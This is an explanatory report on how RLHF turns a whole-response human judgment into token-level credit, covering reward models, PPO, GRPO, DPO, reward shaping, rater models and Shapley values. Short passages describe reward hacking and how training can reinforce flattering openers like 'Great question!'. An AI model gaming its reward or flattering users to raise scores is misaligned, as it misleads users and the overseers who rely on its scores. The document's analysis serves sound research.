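# Assigning credit to individual tokens from whole-response human judgments

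## How does a judgment of a whole response reach a single token?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers until it follows instructions. Next, they collect human comparisons of answers and train a second model to predict them. Then they train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

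People usually judge a whole answer, but the model writes its answer in small pieces, called tokens, and training changes how probable each token is. One judgment therefore has to become many small adjustments. Working out which tokens deserve the reward or the blame is called *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the subject, starting from the observation that a single reward at the end gives little information about which piece caused the outcome.

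Earlier stages of training avoid this difficulty. When a model learns to imitate example answers, each token has its own target, which is the next token in the example. Each token also gets the same weight in the update (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Equal weights make sense there because the developers chose the whole example for the model to copy. But a rater who compares two answers may dislike half of the one they prefer, and the comparison doesn't record that.

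### Tokens and the policy

The pieces are *tokens*: words or parts of words. A language model takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. The *policy* is the model under training, seen as this rule for choosing the next token. For a prompt x and a response y with n tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

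π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which the prompt asks for Australia's capital. The policy's response has three units: "Great question!" (G), "It is Canberra," (A) and "not Sydney." (S). Each unit would really be several tokens, but the arithmetic works the same way if each counts as one. The policy gives G a probability of 0.5 at the start, A 0.8 after G, and S 0.25 after both, so the whole response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

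Training could double that figure by raising S from 0.25 to 0.5. It could also double it by raising G from 0.5 to 1, and then the policy would open every reply to this prompt with "Great question!" Both changes raise the probability of this response by the same amount but affect the policy differently, so the goal of making this response more likely doesn't determine which change training makes.

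A reader can inspect the options when there are three units, but real responses are much longer. Zhang puts the typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens and reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics.

### From comparisons to one score

To collect preferences, developers show raters a prompt with two or more responses. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. The data are noisy. In a 2022 study that Wang and colleagues summarize, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

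The standard way to get a number out of such pairs is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each response has an underlying score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response y to response y′ depends on the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and a lead of 4 points gives about 98%. Only the lead matters, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

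A *reward model* is a network that produces these scores. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small extra layer that outputs one number, and train it on the pairs to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and little changes. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the rater's order. After enough pairs, the network can score responses that no person has seen.

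In the usual design, the extra layer takes its input from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. The network has processed the whole response by that point, so the score depends on all of it. This position is chosen for engineering convenience and doesn't indicate which words were responsible for the score.

Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra response a score of 6. That score means little on its own because the scale has no natural zero. If another response to the same prompt scores 4, the model predicts that raters would prefer the Canberra response 88% of the time.

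### What training maximizes

High scores are not the only goal. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximize

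E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes to them. The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this case it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue reward. The penalty grows without limit if the policy gives probability to text that the reference model treats as impossible, which, as Wang and colleagues note, discourages degenerate output.

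Unlike the other half of this objective, the penalty splits into one term per token, because the probability of a response is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum. There is therefore no need to decide how to divide the penalty among tokens. If the policy gives G a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the log ratio for G is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, choosing G adds about 0.07 to the penalty, whatever happens later in the response.

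The score is a single number for the complete text, and the standard code assigns it as a reward to the final token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it "an interesting contradiction" that developers fit the reward as if the whole response were a single choice but then optimize token by token.

All the methods discussed here update the policy in the same general way. For each token, they compute the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that token more probable in its context, then multiply this direction by a number that Wang and colleagues call the gradient coefficient. The judgment of the whole response affects the token through this coefficient. The token becomes more likely if the coefficient is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the coefficient's size determines how large the change is. Assigning credit therefore means choosing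 how to compute the coefficient, and three methods dominate the literature.

*Proximal policy optimization (PPO)* trains the policy on responses it has just generated. The reward model scores each response, and PPO applies the score as a reward at the last token. Another network, the value function, predicts the final score from each partial response, and PPO uses these predictions to weight tokens differently.

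*Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)* also learns from fresh responses, but it draws several for the same prompt. It takes each response's score, which reflects the judgment, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then assigns the result to every token in that response.

*Direct preference optimization (DPO)* learns from pairs of responses in which a human judgment labels one as preferred. Training increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measuring each against its probability under the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, and its standard form uses a fixed set of pairs rather than generating new responses during training.

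### Two ways to divide a 6

*Credit*, from here on, means the share of a response's score that a method assigns to one token or span. Two simple ways of dividing the Canberra response's 6 points look like this:

| | "Great question!" (G) | "It is Canberra," (A) | "not Sydney." (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last unit | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The upper row shows how standard RLHF code records the reward, and the lower row treats all tokens equally, as GRPO does. Recording the reward at the end still reinforces earlier tokens, because the usual update counts for each token all the reward that comes after it, so the 6 on S also counts towards G and A. Both rows add up to 6, and a comparison between whole responses depends only on the totals.

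Someone who wanted to know the capital would probably choose neither row, because A is the useful part of the response and neither row gives it more credit than its neighbours. It is harder to say how much credit S deserves. For an asker who had Sydney in mind, "not Sydney." is a helpful correction, but it would be nearly worthless as the entire reply. Its contribution depends on what else the response contains. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff, takes this kind of dependence into account.

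G raises a different difficulty. Suppose raters prefer a friendly opening and the reward model has learned this preference, so the response would have scored lower without "Great question!" Then G contributed part of the 6, and a perfectly accurate division would give it some credit, even though it did not make the answer more correct or informative. A *spurious feature* is a property of a response that goes with high scores but does not make the response better. G is one if we assume that praise is worth nothing to the asker. Length is a familiar real example, and Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected challenges of RLHF.

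G can receive undeserved credit in two ways. The reward model may score praise highly, and the division may accurately pass that credit to G. Or the reward model may give praise no weight, and an equal split may still give G its 2 points because it appeared alongside a correct answer. A better method of dividing the score could fix the second problem but not the first. It might make the first worse by more precisely identifying the words that raise ratings through flattery and reinforcing them.

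The division of credit matters because the same parameters produce the replies to all prompts. Making "Great question!" more likely in a reply about Australia therefore tends to make it more likely in a reply about tax. Credit on G strengthens the model's tendency to open with praise, credit on A its tendency to state the answer, and credit on S its tendency to name and rule out a likely mistake, which is welcome in this response but would be tiresome in every response.

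Reinforcing the wrong habit far enough leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In the same Anthropic study, the researchers split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while using the other only as a check. Early in training, the two models gave similar estimates of how much the policies had improved. At high rewards, the model used in training gave higher estimates than the independent one, although larger reward models were more robust to this effect. Because of the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without learned reward models and relied on rules that check the answer and its format.

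A crude division can still work. During training, a policy writes many responses, some of which open with "Great question!" and then name Sydney. Those responses score badly, and G receives part of the penalty. Over enough samples, the gains and losses on an irrelevant opening can largely cancel, provided that praise is not itself associated with higher scores. Zhang calls the equal split a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. In longer responses, more irrelevant tokens share each reward, and it takes more samples to distinguish them from the tokens that affected the score.

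## Does the judgment determine what each token deserves?

A judgment of a whole response doesn't determine what each token deserves. A rater's choice between two responses gives evidence about the difference between their total scores, but many different token rewards produce the same totals, so even unlimited comparisons of complete responses wouldn't determine how to divide a total among the tokens. However, the effect of choosing a particular token on the expected score is a definite number once someone specifies how the policy will finish the response and which alternative to compare the token with.

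### Many divisions with the same totals

Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model at the token level by giving each token a reward r(s, a), where a is the token and s is the *state*, meaning the prompt and all the text before that token. A response's score is the sum of its token rewards, and the rest of the model stays the same.

Take the Canberra response from the previous section, which scores 6, and a rival that opens with the same praise (G) but continues "It is Sydney." and scores 0. Both rows below fit these scores:

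| | G | "It is Canberra," (A) | "not Sydney." (S) | Canberra total | "It is Sydney." after G | Sydney total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even division | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Answer-heavy division | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under both divisions, the model predicts that raters will choose the Canberra response about 99.8% of the time. The even division gives 2 points for praise and subtracts them if a wrong answer follows, while the answer-heavy division gives no points for praise.

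The two rows differ by a *potential*, which is a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. *Potential-based shaping* adds to each reward the change in potential between the state before the token, s, and the state after it, s′:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The general version multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF typically omits it. If Φ is 0 at the start, −2 after G, 1 after G and A, and 0 at the end of any response, the reward for G falls by 2, the reward for A rises by 3, and the reward for S falls by 1. These changes turn the even division into the answer-heavy one. They cancel over a complete response because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once.

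In text generation, any two sets of token rewards that give each response the same total differ only by a potential Φ. Each state contains the whole text so far, so only one path leads to it, and Φ at that state is the accumulated difference between the two sets along that path. The change in Φ at each token is then the difference between its two rewards.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequential tasks in general. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping, and they don't constrain rewards on steps that can never occur. The proof already assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so more or better labels of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

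The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a difference of potentials to the reward, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward can change them unless one knows more about the task. A bonus of 1 point for every "Great question!", with no later deduction, is not a difference of potentials, and a policy could keep collecting it by repeating the phrase.

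Real training stops short of the optimum, though, and by then two equivalent rewards can have produced different policies. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version received a single reward for the complete text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. These sentence rewards are differences of a potential, and their sum differs from the single reward only by a constant. Toxicity fell faster with the sentence rewards and ended at 0.081 on the test prompts, compared with 0.130 with the single reward and 0.192 before training.

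Some methods choose one division of credit without asking raters for more information. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward is one member of the family of equivalent token rewards. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a preference for a whole response holds at every position, so that the winner's tenth token, following the winner's first nine, beats the loser's tenth token, following the loser's first nine. Once the two texts have diverged, this comparison mixes the quality of the tokens with that of the text before them. The method therefore includes a correction that depends only on the two prefixes, and one version of it shrinks the update when the winner's prefix was already better. Nguyen and colleagues report better alignment than with whole-response DPO on instruction following and summarization. This supports using the assumption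 in training, but whole-response labels can't test whether raters would agree with it at each position.

### Credit once the ending is fixed

If the policy finishes any partial response by sampling from its current probabilities, every partial response has an expected score. Suppose that after G, the policy writes A with probability 0.8 and "It is Sydney." with probability 0.2. After A, it adds S with probability 0.25 and otherwise stops, which gives "Great question! It is Canberra." with a score of 4. The expected score after G and A is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5. After G alone, it is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.6. If replies without the praise also average 3.6, the expected score before the policy writes anything is 3.6 too.

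| Unit added | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" (G) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| "It is Canberra," (A) | 3.6 | 4.5 | +0.9 |
| "not Sydney." (S) | 4.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 |

Each change is an *advantage*, which is how much better a choice is than the policy's average choice at that point. The calculation uses only the scores of complete responses and the policy's probabilities, so every equivalent division of the reward gives the same three numbers.

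"not Sydney." earns more than the answer because the policy would probably have named Canberra anyway, but it seldom adds the correction. With a different policy, the same response and score would give different credits. If the policy named Canberra only 10% of the time, the expected score before A would be 0.45, and A would earn 4.05. If it always wrote "not Sydney." after Canberra, S would earn nothing, because the expected score would already be 6 before S appeared.

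A's credit also depends on what it is compared with. It is 0.9 against the policy's average choice, which is usually A, and 4.5 against "It is Sydney." alone.

Zhang builds both dependencies into a definition of causal credit. Let a be the token in question, q the distribution that supplies an alternative a′, and ρ the protocol for everything that follows, including the policy that continues the text and the way the result gets its score. The credit is

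Δ(q; ρ) = E[R(keep a) − R(use a′ instead)]

where R is the final score and both branches begin from the same state. In other words, keep this token or draw an alternative, continue under identical rules, and average the difference. The rules are identical, but the later words need not be, since the policy can respond to the substitution. A different q or ρ defines a different quantity, and Zhang warns against treating all such quantities as a single thing called credit.

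An experimenter can measure this quantity by restoring the situation just before the token and running both branches. By Zhang's restored-state result, the average difference over such runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ if both branches follow the declared protocol. Using the same random draws in both branches may change the noise in the estimate, but it still estimates Δ.

For a chat reply, restoring the situation mostly means giving the model the same prompt and partial response again. This doesn't recover the model's stored intermediate computations or the state of the random sampler, so the match isn't quite exact. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Matteson in which this shortcut added noise to estimates of token credit, and recommends running nominally identical branches several times to see how much they differ. If an agent has edited files or sent messages, the experimenter has to restore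 those as well.

Logged text alone can leave even the sign of the credit undetermined. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which one can picture as an agent that looks up facts in one of two databases. A status light, which the log omits, points to each database half the time. The agent always follows the light, and every logged run succeeds. If database 1 always works and database 0 works only when the light points to it, making the agent always use database 1 would keep success at 100%, while making it always use database 0 would cut success to 50%. Choosing database 1 then deserves a credit of +½. If the databases swap roles, the credit is −½, but the log is the same.

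To estimate credit from logs, an analyst needs a record of everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and each alternative must have had some chance of occurring. Freshly sampled chat replies come close to meeting both conditions, because the software draws each token at random from probabilities the model computes from the visible text. A fixed collection of human-written replies is riskier, since a writer may have known things the text doesn't mention.

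Whole-response scores can still be useful for training. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) fit step rewards to totals by least squares and prove that, even if the individual step rewards are wrong, together they estimate a policy's expected total well when the data cover what that policy does. Learning from totals is then statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The result extends to Bradley-Terry preferences.

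That result is less reassuring for long responses. One factor in the error bound is the number of steps to the power 3/2, which is about 3.5 million for a response of 23,000 tokens, although the true error may be far below the bound. Another factor is how much more often the new policy reaches a state and takes a given action there than the policy that generated the data did. In many tasks, different trajectories pass through the same states, which can keep this ratio much smaller than the same ratio for entire trajectories. In text, however, the final state and token together identify the entire response, so the two ratios are equal.

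Jia and colleagues also prove that any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. This is because advantages are rewards shaped by a potential. With the whole score on the last token and the expected score as Φ, the shaped rewards are the 0, 0.9 and 1.5 in the table above. They sum to 2.4 instead of 6, but every reply to this prompt loses the same 3.6, so no comparison changes. Using the expected scores themselves as rewards (3.6, 4.5 and 6) can produce a worse policy, because they are not differences of a potential and they reward the same correct answer again at each later token.

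### What are raters judging?

The Bradley-Terry formula over token rewards assumes that people respond to the total reward within the text they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the *partial return* and propose that people respond to *regret* instead, meaning how far a series of decisions fell short of the best available ones. When each action has a certain result, as adding a token does, the regret of one step is

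V*(s) − [r(s, a) + V*(s′)]

where V* is the total reward still obtainable from a state by acting as well as possible. Adding these up over a segment of behaviour gives its regret, and the probability of preferring one segment to another is σ of the second segment's regret minus the first's.

One example compares two short clips of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The partial-return model favours the first clip because it contains no penalty so far. The regret model favours the second because its driver did as well as possible from a bad position.

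Knox and colleagues tested both models on preferences from Mechanical Turk workers, who compared segments of a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that served people's interests better. This model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is easier in a small game with explicit rules. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds less well where people lack expertise. For example, a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital would see no mistake in the Sydney response.

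For complete replies to one prompt, the two models make identical predictions, because both replies start from the same state, each token has a certain effect on the text, and both end. Raters' choices therefore can't show which model is right, even though the models give a token's reward different meanings. Suppose that 6 is the best score any reply to the prompt could get:

| Choice | Answer-heavy reward | Reward equal to minus regret |
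|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 0 | 0 |
| "It is Canberra," after the praise | 5 | 0 |
| "not Sydney." after the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Stopping after the answer | −1 | −2 |
| "It is Sydney." after the praise | 0 | −6 |

The three replies total 6, 4 and 0 in the middle column and 0, −2 and −6 in the right-hand one, so the gaps between replies are the same in both columns. But a zero in the right-hand column only means that the policy could not have chosen better at that point. A pointless pleasantry and an essential answer can both get zero, so anyone using these rewards to find the important words would miss "Canberra".

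Developers may be learning rewards of this second kind without intending to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the learned function approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is regret with its sign reversed. The exact optimal advantage is the true reward shaped with the optimal value function V* as the potential, so it leaves the best policies unchanged. An approximation can introduce an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or prolonging it, as happened in some of the paper's grid-world experiments.

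They also apply the idea to conversations, treating each complete reply as a single action. Standard RLHF maximizes the score of the current reply and ignores the turns that follow. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a clarifying question may earn little reward until the next turn. But maximizing the score one reply at a time makes sense if it is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for later turns.

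The two models make different predictions when raters compare unfinished text. If the last token carries the whole score, "Great question! It is Canberra," and "Great question! It is Sydney," both have a partial return of 0. The partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly between them, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer Canberra.

Whether comparisons of fragments can recover token rewards depends on how raters judge the fragments. Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters judge by partial return, comparisons among all possible fragments, including single steps and empty ones, determine the reward of every possible step. If raters judge by regret, a potential cancels out of fragments too, because any amount it adds to the rewards so far is subtracted from the best reward still obtainable. Fragment comparisons would then reveal the optimal advantage but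 leave the underlying reward as ambiguous as before. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers influencing raters to judge by the model that the algorithm assumes.

### Asking people about parts of a response

Researchers can also ask raters where a response goes wrong. Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 for questions that need answers of several sentences. Raters marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and spans with false or unverifiable claims, and they noted missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each type of problem. During training, the language model received these rewards after each part of a sentence, each sentence or the whole answer, depending on the type of problem.

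Labeling spans cost no more than comparing answers, largely because comparing long answers is also slow. Workers took about six minutes per question on either task and were paid $1.65 per question. In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, workers rated the answers from span-based training better overall than those from preference-based training in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. Span-based training also produced fewer factual errors. Preference-based training reduced factual errors too, but the model wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before.

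These rewards come from new judgments rather than from dividing an existing score, and their total can differ from that score, so the potential-shaping guarantee doesn't apply to them. The comparison with preference-based training changed both what workers reported and where the rewards arrived, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to location alone. The labels also didn't reach individual tokens. Two workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, and Wu and colleagues chose the size of the scored units on that basis.

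Mathematics has more natural units because a solution consists of steps that are right or wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with models trained on whole-solution labels, using each to pick the best of 500 attempts at a problem. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data tested. A large reward model supplied the step labels for this comparison, so the comparison tests the value of finer labels more directly than it tests how reliably people provide them.

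More recent work uses human span labels to create better comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in pairs of responses and to give reasons. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 when they only chose the better response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each new version was paired with the previous one and treated as the preferred response. Two versions that differ in one place give much more specific evidence than two unrelated responses, because the rewards on the text before the edit are the same in both and cancel out.

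In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the model trained on these pairs earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary preferences. Most of that gain did not depend on the small steps, since training on only the original and the fully rewritten response reached 1612. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between annotators was moderate on which response was better and negligible on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard the low agreement on spans as outright disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every flaw and might well accept a complaint they had not made themselves.

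They are less sure that every edit improves the response. A half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or aims, so it may deserve a lower score than the original even when the finished revision deserves a higher one. The value of changing one span then depends on which other spans have already changed.

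## How does the Shapley value divide a score among tokens?

The *Shapley value* of a part of a response is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added one at a time. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate to earn a payoff, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept in cooperative game theory. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

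### Scoring every fragment

To apply the Shapley value to a response, an analyst first chooses the *players*, which are the tokens or spans that will share the score. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, which in text is a fragment containing only those tokens or spans. The *payoff function*, v, assigns a score to every coalition, from the empty reply to the full response.

The Canberra response has three players and therefore eight coalitions. Suppose a reward model that favours praise scores them like this:

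| Fragment | Units present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | none | 0 |
| "Great question!" | G | 1 |
| "It is Canberra," | A | 2 |
| "not Sydney." | S | 0 |
| "Great question! It is Canberra," | G, A | 4 |
| "Great question! not Sydney." | G, S | 1 |
| "It is Canberra, not Sydney." | A, S | 4 |
| "Great question! It is Canberra, not Sydney." | G, A, S | 6 |

The praise adds 1 point without the answer and 2 points with it. The correction adds nothing until the answer is there, and then it adds 2. The three units can join in six orders:

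| Order of joining | G adds | A adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, A, S | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| G, S, A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A, G, S | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, S, G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S, G, A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| S, A, G | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **3.5** | **1** |

The bottom row contains the Shapley values. The order of joining is used only in the calculation, and the words keep their places in the text. For example, when S joins before A, the reward model scores "not Sydney." and then "It is Canberra, not Sydney."

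With n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition C that lacks i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For A, it is 1/3 when A joins first, 1/6 when only G is there, 1/6 when only S is there, and 1/3 when A joins last. The value is therefore 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/6 + 5/3 = 3.5.

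A quicker way to get the same numbers is to give each unit its separate score, plus an equal share of any bonus it helps produce. G and A score 1 and 2 separately but 4 together, so their bonus is 1. A and S have a bonus of 2, and having all three adds no further bonus. G therefore gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, A gets 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, and S gets 0 + 1 = 1.

*llmSHAP* (2025) contrasts the Shapley value with a simpler method called *leave-one-out*, which removes each unit in turn from the full response and measures how much the score drops. Here the drops are 2 for G, 5 for A and 2 for S. They add up to 9, but the full response scored only 6. The total is too high because removing either member of a pair removes the whole bonus, so leave-one-out counts each bonus twice.

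### What the axioms mean for text

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the empty one. A reward model's scale has no natural zero, so the credits depend on how the empty response is scored. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training on Shapley credits, sets that score to 0. Adding 9 points to every other score would then leave all preferences between responses unchanged but give each of three units 3 more points of credit. If the empty response's score also rose by 9, the credits would stay the same.

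*Symmetry* requires equal credit for two units that add the same amount to every fragment. If a response states the right answer twice and one statement would have been enough, the two statements share the credit equally. The *null player* axiom gives zero credit to a unit that does not change the score of any fragment. Splitting the reward equally among all units violates this axiom whenever a response contains filler that does not affect the reward model's score.

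*Linearity* applies when a score is a weighted sum of other scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. The credits must then be the same weighted sum of the credits under each of those scores. In the example, suppose a second reward model ignores the greeting. It gives 2 to any fragment that has the answer without the correction, 4 to any that has both, and 0 to the rest. Under this model, the credits are 0 for G, 3 for A and 1 for S.

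The difference between the two reward models' scores is the score for praise, which is 1 point for a greeting without the answer and 2 points for a greeting with it. The Shapley value divides this score into 1.5 for G, 0.5 for A and 0 for S. Adding these to the credits without praise, which are 0, 3 and 1, gives the original credits. Half a point of the answer's credit therefore came from the original reward model scoring praise higher when an answer followed it.

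G's credit falls from 1.5 to 0 between the two reward models, even though the response and the asker's needs stay the same. Shapley credit measures what the scorer rewards, and none of the axioms requires the scorer to reward the right things.

### Credit in the order of writing

The policy writes G, then A, then S. In this order, the tokens get credits of 1, 3 and 2, the differences between the successive prefix scores of 0, 1, 4 and 6. A method that scores each prefix and credits each token with the change therefore computes marginal contributions in one order instead of averaging them over all orders.

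The advantages in the previous section are the same kind of difference, with the expected final score as the payoff. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a corresponding result for teams of agents that act one after another.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give reasons for favouring some orders over others. Their version allows any probability distribution over the orders. It still satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, but it satisfies symmetry only if all orders are equally likely.

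One of their experiments used a model that detected seizures from one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole recording. When the steps were added in time order, credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little information beyond the earlier ones. Similarly, if a response states the right answer twice, adding its tokens in the order they were written gives all the credit to the first statement.

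More importantly for training, the writing order gives S credit for the full effect of the decision to add it. When the policy decides whether to add "not Sydney.", the first two units are already there, and the correction raises the score from 4 to 6, so S gets 2 points. The Shapley value gives S only 1 of those points and gives the other to A, whose credit rises from 2.5 in the shorter response to 3.5 in the full one.

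The usual policy update ignores rewards on earlier tokens, so it would leave out the one point credited to A. Suppose the policy could instead end with a friendly remark that adds 1.5 points to any fragment. The remark would get 1.5 points of credit and the correction would get 1, even though the correction leads to a higher total score. The best policy is the same under either division, but this update can still favour the worse choice.

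Using the writing order also has a weakness, because credit then depends on how the response arranges its points. With the reward model that ignores greetings, the answer and the correction in "It is Canberra, not Sydney." get 2 points each. If "Not Sydney. It is Canberra." has the same score, the correction gets 0 and the answer gets 4. The Shapley values are 3 for the answer and 1 for the correction in both cases. Using the expected final score as the payoff helps, because an opening "Not Sydney." can earn credit if it makes "Canberra" more likely to follow.

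Symmetry fits better when the order doesn't matter. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan et al., 2026) studies responses that offer several recommendations, where the reward is the rating of the best one. If three recommendations have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Sorting the ratings gives these values exactly, without scoring every combination.

Neither calculation shows what would happen if a phrase moved. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat earns 3 points only if it comes after the bag, and a lone glove or two right-hand gloves earn nothing. The sequence and every part of it score 0, so all the Shapley values are 0, even though drawing the bag first would have earned 9 points.

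### What replaces the missing words?

The axioms determine a unique division only for a given payoff function. The same prediction can therefore have many Shapley values, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out for machine learning in general. In text, the division depends heavily on how the payoff function treats the words outside a coalition.

Consider a reward model that gives 6 points for naming Canberra and ignores everything else. The policy names Canberra 80% of the time, and it writes "not Sydney." only after Canberra. Leaving out the greeting, three ways of treating missing words give three divisions:

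| Treatment of missing words | Nothing kept | Only A kept | Only S kept | Both kept | A's credit | S's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Let the policy rewrite them without seeing later words | 4.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rewrite them to fit the later words | 4.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Deletion gives the answer all 6 points. If the policy instead rewrites the missing words, the answer gets much less, because the policy would usually have produced "Canberra" anyway. If the rewritten words must also fit the words that remain, "not Sydney." gets half the credit even though it doesn't affect the reward model's score, because its presence is evidence that "Canberra" came before it.

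*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls payoffs of the last kind *conditional* and contrasts them with *interventional* payoffs, which ignore such correlations. Conditional payoffs can give credit to a feature that has no effect of its own. Some researchers want this because it can reveal that one feature is a proxy for another, as a postcode can be for race. Interventional payoffs give such a feature no credit, but they require scoring unnatural inputs, such as "It is Sydney, not Sydney."

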